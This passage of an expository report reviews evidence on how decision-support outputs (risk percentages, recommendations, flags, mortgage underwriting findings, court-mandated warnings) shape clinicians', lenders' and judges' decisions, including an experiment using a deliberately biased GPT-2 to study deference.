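Interviews and a survey of the anaesthetists suggested why the percentage alone might not have been enough. They usually made decisions about nausea by intuition. Combining a percentage with everything else they knew took effort, often at busy moments, and nausea was not their main concern. Some said a recommendation would make the tool easier to use.

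The team then reintroduced the model with a recommendation beside the risk. Kappen, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model*, compared patients treated before and after this version was introduced. This time, the patients treated afterwards were sick less often. The table shows the results of both studies, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

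| | Risk only | Risk with a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Randomised by anaesthetist | Before and after, not randomised |
| Patients analysed | 11,613, including day patients | 1,483, all staying in hospital |
| Change in preventive treatment | 2.0 times the usual rate (1.6 to 2.4) | 0.5 more drugs per higher-risk patient (0.4 to 0.6) |
| Odds ratio for nausea or vomiting | 0.97 (0.87 to 1.10) | 0.60 (0.43 to 0.83) |
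| Odds ratio in high-risk patients | No clear difference from other patients | 0.45 (0.28 to 0.72) |

In the first study's control group, 43 per cent of patients were sick. With that starting rate, an odds ratio of 0.60 would mean about 31 per cent were sick, a difference most patients would probably notice.

The two studies are only partly comparable. They used the same model in the same hospital, which removes many of the usual differences between studies. But no one randomised anaesthetists between the two forms of output, so anything else that changed during the second study could have affected its result. Of the 42 senior anaesthetists in the second study, 34 had taken part in the first trial and received its findings. They therefore knew that the extra drugs had not been enough, and might have prescribed more regardless of what the screen showed.

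The estimated improvement is also larger than expected from earlier trials, which gives some reason for caution. Those trials found that a preventive drug lowers the risk by around 30 per cent. Half an extra drug per patient should then lower it by around 15 per cent, from 43 per cent to about 37 per cent, an odds ratio of about 0.76. That is within the study's interval but is a much smaller effect than its estimate of 0.60. The drugs may have gone to the patients who would benefit most, or part of the estimated benefit may be due to chance or to other changes in care.

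Kappen and colleagues acknowledge the problem of time but think the tool probably caused the improvement, because prescribing and benefit both rose with predicted risk. A general improvement in care would not necessarily produce that pattern. It is less clear that the recommendation worked because it was an instruction, since it also showed doctors how many drugs suited each level of risk, which the percentage did not. The teaching sessions in the first trial covered how well the drugs worked but deliberately set no number of treatments for a given risk. A printed table linking risks to treatments might have helped as much. To find out, researchers would need to randomise doctors at the same time to usual care, the risk alone, the risk with such a table, or the risk with a recommendation for each patient.

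Both studies measured preventive treatment and how often patients were sick, but neither tested whether doctors would accept bad advice. The first tool gave no advice. The second tool's recommendations largely followed international guidelines, and the researchers did not include any deliberately wrong ones. But the model omits some things anaesthetists know, such as whether a patient is likely to need opioids, which can cause nausea, or has a condition that makes one of the drugs risky. An anaesthetist who sees only a percentage has to consider these before choosing a drug, while one who sees a recommended treatment might not. Neither study reports how often this happened, and the first trial did not actively look for side effects.

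The cut-offs for the recommendations also reflected a choice about how much needless treatment to accept. The 2015 paper concludes that a hospital aiming to eliminate nausea would have to set lower cut-offs and use drugs more liberally.

A later study at a university-affiliated hospital, *Automated feedback modestly improves perioperative treatment adherence of postoperative nausea and vomiting*, covered 57,401 patients. Staff first received emails about which of their patients had been sick after surgery, and later also received daily emails recommending treatment for the next patients. Adherence improved only modestly. Staff never saw the risks without the recommendations, so the study can't be used to compare the two forms, but it suggests that recommendations don't always have a large effect.

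### Biased advice about emergency calls

An online experiment did include advice that people should have resisted. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) recruited 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical expertise. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to an invented crisis hotline about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. Participants were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether each summary described him as African-American or Caucasian, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

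One group of participants decided without help. The others received advice from one of two versions of the language model GPT-2. The researchers had trained one version on 2,000 short sentences so that it suggested calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. The other version showed no such difference. Some participants saw the output as a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw either a flag stating that the model had marked the call for risk of violence or no flag.

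Without advice, neither clinicians nor lay participants were clearly more likely to call the police for African-American or Muslim men, but both groups were more likely to do so when the biased model gave recommendations. With these recommendations, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for Caucasian men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. With flags from the same model, these ratios were 1.12 and 0.79, and neither was clearly different from 1.

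Each figure in the table is the odds that people called the police when the model suggested it, divided by the odds when the model did not, so 1 means the output had no influence.

| | Recommendation | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, unbiased model | 2.74 (1.76 to 4.25) | 1.57 (1.04 to 2.38) |
| Clinicians, biased model | 2.82 (1.81 to 4.40) | 0.87 (0.57 to 1.33) |
| Lay participants, unbiased model | 2.87 (1.95 to 4.21) | 1.18 (0.80 to 1.73) |
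| Lay participants, biased model | 3.82 (2.66 to 5.48) | 0.99 (0.69 to 1.43) |

If a clinician would call the police in 30 per cent of cases when the model did not suggest it, an odds ratio of 2.82 would raise that to about 55 per cent when it did. The clinicians therefore fell far short of following every recommendation, but they followed enough to pass on the bias.

### How the form lets bias through

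The gap that a biased model creates between two groups of patients depends on two things:

gap in police calls = difference in how often the model suggests the police × how much a suggestion raises the chance of calling them

Suppose a model suggests calling the police for 60 per cent of African-American men and 30 per cent of otherwise similar Caucasian men, and each suggestion raises the chance of a police call by 25 percentage points. The resulting gap in police calls is 0.30 × 25, or 7.5 percentage points. If the suggestions don't influence decisions, there is no gap, however biased the model is. An unbiased model suggests the police equally often for both groups, so the form of its output creates no gap even if people follow it closely. This is why the form affected fairness only when the model was biased.

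The same arithmetic shows a drawback of flags. An output format that weakens the influence of biased suggestions will also weaken the influence of unbiased ones unless people can tell them apart. Lay participants either could not tell them apart or did not try. They largely ignored the flags from both models, which protected them from bad advice but also made the tool nearly useless.

Clinicians may have done better, since they responded to the unbiased model's flags but not to the biased model's. Adam and colleagues conclude that flags left clinicians enough room to use their own judgement. They suggest that the biased model recommended calling the police so often that clinicians found it unreasonable. If so, clinicians noticed that the model recommended the police too often, which is easier than noticing that it treated some groups unfairly. They might not have noticed the same bias in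 a model that recommended the police less often overall.

The evidence that clinicians told the two models apart is also borderline. Dividing 1.57 by 0.87 gives a ratio of 1.8, but the published intervals imply a range of about 1.0 to 3.3, so the difference could be due to chance. The evidence that biased recommendations influenced clinicians more than biased flags is much stronger, with a ratio of 3.2 and a range of about 1.8 to 6. The same comparison for the unbiased model gives a ratio of 1.7, with a range from just under 1 to 3.2. There is therefore good evidence that flags reduced clinicians' acceptance of biased advice, but weaker evidence about how much they reduced acceptance of useful advice.

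It is unclear whether that advice was useful, because the study reports how decisions varied with race and religion but not whether each decision was right. Advice from an unbiased model can still be wrong, and some of the biased model's suggestions to call the police may have been sensible.

The two forms also differed in more than wording. A recommendation named an action for every call, either "police" or "medical help", while the flag system showed either a warning or a blank space. The blank may partly explain why flags had less influence, although judges in Virginia seem to have read an empty box as advice. But the instructions told participants to call the police if a man might be violent, so a flag for risk of violence came close to recommending a call to the police. Flags still had strikingly little effect on lay participants.

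Adam and colleagues' flag, unlike the percentage in Utrecht, gave no level of risk, so participants might have taken it to mean anything from a slight chance of violence to near certainty. They also lacked the anaesthetists' teaching sessions, and had no patients they would see again and no one to answer to. These differences may help to explain why the anaesthetists responded strongly to the percentage while the lay participants ignored the flag.

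The experiment ended in 2021 and used GPT-2, which was already an old model. Participants saw at most one sentence from it per call. A current system can describe the patient, estimate the risk, recommend an action and argue for it in a single answer. Readers may defer more than these participants did if they accept the argument, or less if they find a mistake in it. The experiment does not show which will happen more often.

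### Whether tools that recommend succeed more often

Kawamoto, Houlihan and colleagues (2005), in *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems*, reviewed 70 randomised trials of tools that help clinicians to decide. The tools significantly improved clinical practice in 68 per cent of the trials. Of the 15 features that the review considered might explain success, four independently predicted it. One was giving a recommendation instead of only an assessment (P = 0.0187). The others were giving support automatically as part of normal work, giving it at the time and place of the decision, and using a computer.

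Of the 32 systems that had all four features, 30 succeeded. By subtraction, about 46 per cent of the systems that lacked at least one succeeded. This gap is for all four features together, so it does not show how much a recommendation contributes. The review found direct experimental support for three other features, such as asking clinicians to record why they had not followed a recommendation, but its finding about recommendations comes from a statistical comparison of different systems across trials. Systems that made recommendations may have differed from the rest in other ways, for example by dealing with simpler problems for which everyone agreed on the right treatment.

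Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues (2013), in *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems*, criticised the statistics behind the earlier review. It had tested 15 features on 71 comparisons, of which only 23 were failures. With so few failures, some features will seem to matter by chance, and their effects are likely to look too large. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten failures per feature, and by that standard the review would have needed about 460 studies. Research on prescribing tools has the same problem. Mollon, Chong and colleagues (2009), in *Features predicting the success of computerized decision support for prescribing*, set out to examine 28 features but found only 41 suitable trials.

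Roshanov and colleagues' own analysis covered 162 trials, 58 per cent of them successful. It did not test the finding about recommendations, and could hardly have done so, because it included only systems that gave advice and excluded those that merely summarised patient information. It did test two of the other features that had predicted success in 2005, automatic support and support at the time of care, and found no clear association with success for either. That is a reason to be less confident in the finding about recommendations too, though it is not evidence against it.

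Although Lobach had co-written the 2005 review, he too wrote, in *The road to effective clinical decision support* (2013), that researchers still did not understand what makes these tools effective, and that their knowledge might even have declined.

In these reviews, a trial could also count as a success if clinicians carried out more of the tests or treatments that the tool promoted, whether or not patients became healthier. In the six earlier reviews that supplied Roshanov and colleagues' trials, between 52 and 64 per cent of studies found that care improved, but only 15 to 31 per cent of those that measured patients' health found that it improved. The first Utrecht trial is an example of this gap. A tool could also raise the average quality of care while leading clinicians to make mistakes with unusual patients, and neither review counted such mistakes separately.

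### Making a recommendation hard to refuse

In Roshanov and colleagues' analysis, the feature most strongly associated with success was requiring clinicians to give a reason for overriding the advice. Systems with this requirement had about 11 times the odds of success, although the confidence interval ran from 2 to 64. Virginia's judges also had to explain in writing when they departed from a recommendation. In both cases, it is hard to separate the recommendation's influence from the effort of rejecting it. Two tools that display "do not prescribe" may have very different effects if only one requires an explanation for overriding it.

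Roshanov and colleagues describe a trial that shows the danger of making a recommendation hard to refuse. The blood thinner warfarin interacts with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, and a computer alert warned prescribers who were about to give a patient both. To continue, they had to state that the patient had a particular kind of pneumonia, or bypass the computer and contact the pharmacist. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned the prescriber and recommended stopping the two orders. Both groups received a recommendation, but the computer's was much harder to refuse.

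Prescribers abandoned the order in 57 per cent of cases with the computer alert and 13 per cent with the phone call. The alert led far more prescribers to follow the advice, but it also delayed treatment that patients needed, the antibiotic in two cases and warfarin in two others, and the investigators stopped the trial early.

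## Automated underwriting findings and loan officers

The warfarin alert was hard to refuse because overriding it took prescribers extra work. A US mortgage lender that goes against its software's recommendation may also have to bear losses it could otherwise have passed on. Most American mortgages go through government-backed programmes, including those of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies under federal control that buy loans from lenders. Each company provides software that assesses a loan application and returns a recommendation, which the industry calls a finding. The lender makes the decision, but the finding affects which documents the lender must collect, how easily it can sell the loan, and who pays if the loan is found to break the rules.

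### From application to finding

*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) describes how lenders usually process a mortgage application. A loan officer checks the borrower's credit score, suggests a type of loan and helps to gather payslips, tax returns and bank statements. The lender enters the details into an automated underwriting system and sends the documents to a separate department, where an underwriter makes the final decision. The loan officer therefore usually cannot override the system's finding, but can influence the data used to produce it.

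Fannie Mae's system, Desktop Underwriter, assessed 63 per cent of applications for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages in 2018 and 2019. Freddie Mac's Loan Product Advisor assessed 14 per cent, and a scorecard from the Federal Housing Administration, which insures many loans with small down payments, assessed 11 per cent.

Fannie Mae's *B3-2-03, Risk Factors Evaluated by DU* (2025) lists what Desktop Underwriter considers. The factors from the credit report include late payments, credit card use, foreclosures and recent applications for credit. A payment that was 30 days late within the past three months counts for more than one from several years ago. The system also considers the down payment, savings, existing debts relative to income, the type of property and the purpose of the loan. Strengths can offset weaknesses, so a large down payment may make up for a poor credit history. Some information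 can only help, such as a record of rent payments, which can improve the assessment of certain borrowers.

Fannie Mae does not publish the formula that combines these factors. According to Bhutta and colleagues, Freddie Mac's system considers similar factors, and neither system is allowed to use race, ethnicity or neighbourhood.

The finding shows whether the risk is acceptable and whether the loan meets the programme's rules, such as the maximum loan size. The table compares Fannie Mae's most and least favourable findings, using its *B3-2-05, Approve/Eligible Recommendations* (2015) and *B3-2-07* (2019).

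| | Approve/Eligible | Refer with Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable credit risk | Yes | Not for a loan that relies on Desktop Underwriter |
| Limited protection from liability | Yes, if the loan meets further requirements | No |
| Sale to Fannie Mae | Yes, once the lender has met all the approval conditions | Only as a manually underwritten loan, where the rules allow it |
| The lender's next step | Complete the conditions in the report | Check the data, resubmit, and possibly underwrite by hand |

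"Approve/Ineligible" falls between these and means that the loan's risk is acceptable but it breaks a programme rule. If correcting the data doesn't change that finding, the lender may again underwrite by hand, according to Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide*.

Freddie Mac calls its two risk classes "Accept" and "Caution". Its *Collateral Representation and Warranty Relief with an Appraisal* shows that the risk class appears in the same summary as the loan's eligibility for purchase. If a loan gets an "Accept", some lenders can skip the property appraisal, and Freddie Mac then frees them from liability for the property's value and condition.

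### Why a finding is more than information

When a lender sells a mortgage, it promises that the loan meets the buyer's rules. If one of these promises, called representations and warranties, proves false, the buyer can make the lender buy the loan back. Under Freddie Mac's *Selling Representation and Warranty Framework*, the company will not demand repurchase for certain breaches if the mortgage meets its criteria. Fannie Mae's limited waiver gives lenders similar protection, but not for loans with a "Refer with Caution" finding.

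This protection can change the lender's best decision even if the lender learns nothing about the borrower from it. Suppose a lender earns $3,000 if the borrower repays a loan and loses $60,000 if the borrower defaults and the buyer returns the loan. Without the protection, the buyer finds a fault in half of defaulted loans and returns them, so each default costs the lender $30,000 on average. With the protection, the buyer returns one in 20, and the average cost is $3,000.

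In this invented example, refusing a good borrower (C1) costs the lender $3,000. A default (C2) costs it $30,000 without protection and $3,000 with protection. Under the rule p > C1/(C1 + C2), a lender without protection should refuse anyone whose predicted probability of default, p, is above 3,000/33,000, or about 9 per cent. With protection, the cut-off rises to 3,000/6,000, or 50 per cent. A borrower with a 10 per cent risk would therefore get the loan only if the lender had protection. The contrast is deliberately large, but it shows how a lender could follow findings closely without trusting the software.

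There is some evidence that real lenders think this way. When Freddie Mac (2014) announced changes to its repurchase rules, it reported that some lenders thought the risk of repurchase had contributed to credit overlays, which are standards that lenders add to those in the software. However, these lenders had an interest in looser liability rules.

The protection is incomplete. Under Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide*, a lender loses the waiver if the loan data change by more than a permitted amount and the lender does not resubmit them. Fannie Mae's *B3-2-01, General Information on DU* (2021) also requires lenders to use "prudent underwriting judgment" and to investigate contradictory information. If the credit report shows a foreclosure that the software missed, for instance, the lender must work out whether the loan still complies. Lenders must therefore read the file even after a positive finding,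 although underwriters and loan officers typically look at the findings report first.

Some lenders give their staff less freedom than Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac do. UHM's *TPO Freddie Mac Standard Product Summary* requires an "Accept" and forbids manual underwriting. Windsor Mortgage's *Prime Jumbo 2 AUS* (2024), which covers loans above the usual size limits, does not allow "Caution" findings either. Underwriters handling these products must follow a negative finding even if they disagree with it, although a positive finding is still only a recommendation.

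Freddie Mac's *Tips for Reviewing Caution Mortgages* (2024) warns that loan officers may treat a negative finding, "Caution", as binding, though more information could change it to an "Accept". Freddie Mac gives no figures for how often this happens. A loan officer who understands the finding might also drop the application because manual underwriting takes longer and other customers are waiting.

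### How often lenders override findings

Bhutta and colleagues analysed nearly 9 million mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders denied about 7 per cent of those that the software had recommended for approval and about 60 per cent of the rest. In the industry, a high-side override is a denial despite a positive finding, and a low-side override is an approval despite a negative one. A negative finding here is any finding other than "Approve/Eligible" or its equivalent, including those for low-risk loans that broke a programme rule.

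About 94 per cent of applications received a positive finding. Of every 1,000 applications, lenders denied about 66 despite a positive finding (high-side overrides) and approved about 24 without one (low-side overrides). Roughly two-thirds of all denied applications had received a positive finding.

Lenders and software agreed in 91 per cent of cases, but they would have agreed in about 85 per cent if the denials of each had been assigned at random.

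Many high-side overrides may not be real disagreements with the software. Bhutta and colleagues describe the two decisions as

software's decision = g(X, u)

lender's decision = h(X*, u, w, r) + e

X stands for the facts that lenders report to the government, such as credit score and income, and u stands for other facts that the software uses, such as savings. The lender may apply stricter standards to the same facts, which is why h differs from g. The lender may also have corrected the facts since the software ran (X*) or know something the software doesn't consider (w). It may also discriminate illegally by race (r) or make a random mistake (e).

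If the property's appraisal comes in low after a positive finding, the lender may refuse a loan that the software would also have rejected with the new figure. Counting that refusal as an override makes the lender look more independent of the software than it was. Low-side overrides, in which the lender makes a loan despite a negative finding, can also be misleading, since the lender may accept that the loan breaks Fannie Mae's rules but be willing to keep it on its own books.

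A threshold comparison like those in Virginia and Kentucky would help show how much the findings influence decisions. It would require the risk score behind each finding, but the reported data contain only the finding. Even with the score, any jump at the threshold would combine the effects of the recommendation, the liability waiver and the easier sale of the loan, because all three can change there.

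### Overrides and race

Lenders and software disagreed more often about Black applicants than about White ones. The published rates also make it possible to estimate how many disagreements went in each direction. Subtracting the software's denial rate from the lenders' gives high-side minus low-side overrides, while the disagreement rate gives their sum. Therefore

high-side overrides = (disagreement rate + lenders' denial rate − software's denial rate) / 2

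The last two columns of the table use this formula. The published rates are whole percentages, so the estimates could be wrong by up to three-quarters of a point.

| Per 100 applications | Denied by lender | Negative finding | Disagreement | High-side overrides | Low-side overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 8 | 5 | 8 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Black | 18 | 14 | 15 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| Hispanic | 11 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
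| Asian | 10 | 5 | 8 | 6.5 | 1.5 |

Black applicants received more low-side overrides (approvals despite a negative finding) than White applicants because far more of them had negative findings. When Bhutta and colleagues compared applicants with similar finances, lenders were more likely to deny minority applicants after both positive and negative findings.

The gap between the denial rates of Black and White applicants was about 9 percentage points. It fell to 4.3 points among applicants with the same automated underwriting finding, and to 2 points after the researchers also controlled for credit score, debts, down payment, income, the lender and other factors. The remaining gap was 1.4 points for Asian applicants and about 1 point for Hispanic applicants. A study from the early 1990s had found gaps of around 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants after similar adjustments.

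Bhutta and colleagues doubt that discrimination explains all of the remaining gap. The software cannot use race, yet it was 1.5 percentage points less likely to approve Black applicants than White applicants who looked the same in the data. Black applicants must therefore have differed on something the researchers could not see, such as savings, and lenders with strict overlays might have responded to that difference too.

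To test this idea, the researchers measured how strict each of the 100 largest lenders was with White applicants. The strictest third had an unexplained Black–White gap of 3.8 points, compared with 0.7 points for the least strict third. Strict but race-neutral standards would produce this pattern if they happened to exclude more Black applicants. The pattern does not rule out bias, however, because a lender that overrides more findings also has more opportunities to do so unfairly.

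Removing personal contact did not close the unexplained gap for Black applicants, which was 1.9 points larger at online lenders than elsewhere. Earlier research was more favourable to algorithms. *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that in-person lenders rejected minority applicants about 6 per cent more often than comparable applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. Bhutta and colleagues object that this research did not control for credit scores, a serious omission when Black applicants' average score was about 40 points lower. In the *Journal of Finance* version of their own study, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) still report an unexplained gap of 1 to 2 points.

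### Checking whether overrides were justified

A bank that wants to monitor overrides needs to record the original finding, the final decision and the reason for any difference. Federal rules now require much of this. Since 2018, all but small lenders have had to report the software they used, its finding and at least one reason for every denial. Regulators can therefore compare override rates across lenders and groups of applicants.

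The reasons lenders give for denials are useful but not conclusive. For the unexplained denials of minority applicants, lenders often cited an incomplete application or trouble verifying information. These applicants may have had more complicated finances, or staff may have given them less help. In a survey of people who got mortgages, Black borrowers were almost 10 percentage points more likely than similar White borrowers to have had to redo paperwork because of processing delays. Poor service may therefore cause an override that looks like a neutral decision about missing documents.

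Low-side overrides are easier to check afterwards than high-side ones. The bank has made the loans, so it can compare their default rate with that of loans the software only just approved. After a high-side override there is no loan to observe, just as bail researchers can't observe what detained defendants would have done if released.

Bhutta and colleagues provide indirect evidence on high-side overrides by comparing lenders. Among 48 lenders that sold government-insured loans, the stricter ones had fewer borrowers fall at least 60 days behind within a year, even after adjusting for credit score, debts and down payment. Their extra refusals seem to have screened out some real risk. But it is doubtful that they screened out enough to justify turning away so many others, since the government would have borne most of the losses.

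### Showing a score to credit committees

The lenders in these mortgage data all had the findings, so the data cannot show how they would have behaved without them. *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) describes a randomised trial that varied what staff saw at a bank that lent mainly to small businesses. The bank had relied on its staff's personal knowledge of borrowers, and the trial gave its credit committees a computer-generated credit score for applicants.

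The score made the committees more productive, reduced managers' involvement in approving loans and made lending more profitable. The research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action (2014) explains in its summary that a single, easily understood number helped committees resolve more of the difficult cases. The benefit seems to come simply from better information.

Another part of the trial suggests otherwise. Some committees received no new information but expected the score to become available after they had evaluated the application. *The Incentive Effect of IT* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2013) reports that their output rose almost as much as that of committees who saw the score. They could not have been deferring to a score they had not seen. Paravisini and Schoar conclude that the prospect of a score gave committee members more reason to use what they already knew. Managers could later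 compare a committee's decision with the score, so a lazy decision would be easier to spot.

A score can therefore change decisions before anyone reads it. Measures such as the switch fraction miss this effect because they start from the person's first answer, which may already be more careful than usual. Comparing committees with and without scores would capture the effect, but researchers could mistake it for deference. The score itself may not have been essential, since the prospect of a second opinion from a colleague might have worked as well. The trial also did not compare a score with a recommendation to approve or refuse.

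Better effort by staff matters most where they can act on what they know. *Machine + man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020) reports a field experiment on the role of human discretion alongside AI-based lending models. A lender who can correct a model's mistakes can also make its good predictions worse, so judging the value of discretion requires tracking how the loans perform and comparing them with loans from lenders who had no discretion.

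### Changing the data until the finding changes

Staff who cannot override a finding may still be able to change the software's inputs. Suppose a lender's system rejects applicants whose monthly debts exceed 45 per cent of their income. A borrower with monthly debts of $2,760 and income of $6,000 has a ratio of 46 per cent and fails. If the loan officer raises the recorded income to $6,140, the ratio falls to just under 45 per cent and the borrower passes. A predicted probability would hardly move, because the borrower's risk has barely changed. The officer therefore has much more reason to look for the extra $140 when the software gives a finding than when it gives a probability, particularly if the officer is paid for each completed loan.

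The extra income might be genuine. After a "Refer with Caution", Fannie Mae tells lenders to look for errors and missing information and to resubmit the application if they find any. A loan officer who remembers the borrower's overtime pay would enter the same change as one who invents it.

To help lenders detect the second kind, Desktop Underwriter displays a warning when the number of resubmissions is unusually high. Fannie Mae's *B3-2-11, DU Underwriting Findings Report* (2022) explains that these resubmissions may result from data manipulation. The warning does not alter the finding, and its absence does not mean that Fannie Mae accepts the data. The warning would also miss an officer who has learned from past cases roughly where the cut-off is and enters the necessary figure the first time.

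Even honest corrections can distort the results if lenders look harder for some errors than for others. Suppose that 100 of 200 applications should pass and 100 should fail, but errors in the data reverse the result for 10 in each group. At first, 100 pass, including 10 that should have failed. If the lender then checks only the failures, it finds the 10 good applications and resubmits them. Now 110 pass instead of 100, because the 10 that should have failed are still among them. Fannie Mae requires lenders to confirm the accuracy of all the data they submit, which would prevent this if they checked positive findings as carefully as negative ones, but they have less reason to do so when they wanted a positive finding.

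A bank could look for manipulation by comparing loans that passed on the first attempt with loans that passed after several. A higher default rate in the second group would be suspicious but not proof, because applicants who needed several attempts probably started closer to the cut-off. The evidence would be stronger if their loans defaulted more often than first-attempt passes with the same final data.

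### The 620 credit-score rule

Until November 2025, Desktop Underwriter also applied a simpler cut-off, a minimum credit score of 620 for a single borrower or a minimum average of 620 for joint borrowers. Fannie Mae's *Announcement SEL-2025-09* (2025) removed this minimum for new applications from 16 November. The change followed a similar one at Freddie Mac, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Fannie Mae Ending Its Hard 620 Score Cutoff* (2025).

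A rule like this can lead to a higher default rate among borrowers just above the cut-off than among those just below it. Suppose 100 people with a score of 619 and 100 with a score of 620 apply for mortgages, and 10 in each group would default if given one. The lender approves 90 of the applicants with a score of 620 after few questions, and 9 of them default. It examines the applicants with a score of 619 closely and approves only the 40 with the best finances, of whom 2 default. The default rate is then 10 per cent for borrowers with a score of 620 and 5 per cent for those with a score of 619.

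Such a jump has two possible explanations. Lenders may have become careless above 620 because they could easily sell those loans and pass on the risk. Or they may have adopted 620 as their own rule of thumb, treating a lower score as an implicit recommendation to take extra care, whether or not they meant to sell the loan. Default rates alone cannot distinguish these explanations. It would help to know whether the jump also appears in loans that lenders always intended to keep, and whether the chance of selling a loan changed at 620.

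The end of the rule may provide new evidence, because a borrower with a score of 615 and a large down payment can now receive an "Approve/Eligible" finding if the rest of the assessment is good enough. If lenders still treat 619 and 620 very differently, the cut-off has survived as a habit or an overlay. Pennymac, which buys loans from other lenders, adopted Fannie Mae's change with exceptions in *Announcement 25-119*, so the minimum did not disappear everywhere at once.

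A simple before-and-after comparison would still be hard to interpret, because Fannie Mae made other changes to the software on the same weekend. Fannie Mae's *B3-5.1-01, General Requirements for Credit Scores* (2026) also still requires credit scores for most loans and provides for price adjustments based on them. A lender might therefore approve a borrower with a score of 615 but charge more, and a study of approvals alone would miss the higher price.

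## Disclaimers, warnings and intended-use labels

Fannie Mae describes its findings as recommendations and tells lenders to use their own judgement, even though a positive finding brings legal and financial benefits. Makers of other tools call the output "decision support" or "analysis only", or attach a warning about its limits. These labels and warnings don't change the output, the cut-off or the consequences, but they could change how people use a tool if they make users check its output more carefully or feel freer to reject it.

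### The argument for "decision support"

The simplest defence of the label is that it is true. Judges sign bail orders and doctors sign prescriptions, and they can ignore the software, as many do. Users who read the label also learn that they are responsible for the result, which may make them more careful.

A person can make the final decision and still be strongly influenced by a recommendation. Kentucky's judges kept their discretion, yet lenient recommendations made them considerably more lenient in close cases. Albright also describes research on sentencing guidelines that used calculation mistakes as a natural experiment. When a mistake made the recommended sentence too high or too low, it affected the sentence the judge imposed.

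Lawmakers have sometimes avoided distinguishing between tools that make decisions and tools that support them. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill in the US Congress, covers any computation that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making". As Albright points out, that includes both binding rules and tools that only weakly inform a person. A definition this broad does not help a buyer tell whether a tool influences decisions strongly or weakly.

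None of this evidence tests the label. To do that, researchers would need to give two groups the same output and call it "decision support" for only one of them. If recommendations work partly by shielding judges from blame, as Albright argues, a label that makes the judge responsible for the decision might weaken the recommendations' effect. But if a judge released someone against advice and that person committed a crime, the advice would still be on file, so the label might change little.

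### The warnings in State v. Loomis

A court-ordered warning is a stronger measure than a label. Eric Loomis, whose sentencing judge had seen his COMPAS scores, argued that using a secret formula violated his right to due process. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal but required a written warning before judges use such scores, according to the *Harvard Law Review* comment *State v. Loomis*. The warning goes in the presentence report, which gives the judge background on the offender. The table lists the warning's main points and what a judge can learn from each about adjusting the score.

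| Warning | How a judge should adjust the score |
|---|---|
| The developer keeps the method secret, including how it weighs each factor | Unclear |
| The scores use group data, so they identify high-risk groups and not particular high-risk people | No clear adjustment, since any statistical prediction uses group data |
| No study has validated the tool for Wisconsin's population, and such tools need regular updating | Unclear, since the score could be too high or too low |
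| Some studies question whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk | Perhaps downwards for minority offenders, by an unknown amount |
| The developer designed it for decisions that corrections staff make after sentencing | Give it less weight in sentencing, but how much less is unclear |

A judge who takes these warnings seriously knows that a score of 7 may be wrong, but not whether it is too high or too low.

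The court also barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and required them to explain which other factors support the sentence. But it did allow them to use a low score to divert someone from prison, so a higher score can leave a similar person inside. Virginia's tool was also meant only to divert people from prison, and an empty box there seems to have counted against defendants.

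### Testing the warnings

*Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested whether Wisconsin's solution works. The study used fifty past cases in which it was known whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. Its participants, 878 lay people in the United States with jury experience, estimated the likelihood of reoffending and decided whether to grant bail.

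Max Planck Law's summary of the experiment, *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, reports that the warnings changed participants' estimates of risk and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. Participants also became no better at identifying people who went on to reoffend. Putting the warnings in simpler language and adding that the predictions had low accuracy gave essentially the same results.

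A warning can change a participant's risk estimate without changing her decision. Suppose she thinks a defendant's risk is 30 per cent and the tool predicts 60 per cent. Without a warning, she moves halfway towards the tool's prediction, to 45 per cent. With one, she moves only a third of the way, to 40 per cent. If she detains anyone above 35 per cent, she detains this defendant in both cases. The warning would change her decision only for defendants close to her cut-off, and a warning with a modest effect may change too few decisions for a study to detect.

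Asking participants to decide first without the prediction might also have hidden an effect of the warnings, because people may not want to change a decision they have already made. The researchers therefore ran a version without that first decision. The mandated warnings still made no difference to bail decisions. The results also stayed the same when the researchers included more cases of violent crime.

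Engel and Grgić-Hlača then tried stronger measures, telling participants how the cases had turned out and rewarding them for correct answers. This had a small effect, for which the statistical evidence was weak. When the researchers added strong graphical warnings as well, participants clearly followed the advice less often, but they mostly rejected it in the wrong cases, following it less when it was closer to the truth.

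Reducing deference to a tool can lead to worse decisions. In an invented example, a tool gives correct advice in 70 of 100 cases and wrong advice in 30, and people follow 80 per cent of each. They decide correctly in 62 cases, by following correct advice in 56 and rejecting wrong advice in 6. If a warning cuts their use of correct advice to 70 per cent but leaves their use of wrong advice unchanged, the number of correct decisions falls to 55.

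Judges might respond differently, because they have more experience of such cases than jurors do and their decisions affect real people. But a judge in Wisconsin sees the same warning in every report that includes COMPAS scores and may stop noticing it, much as nurses stop noticing alarms. The experiment also concerned bail, while the court's warning applies to sentencing. The findings give reason to doubt that a warning is enough to protect defendants, but they do not show that judges always ignore warnings.

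### When decision support is a medical device

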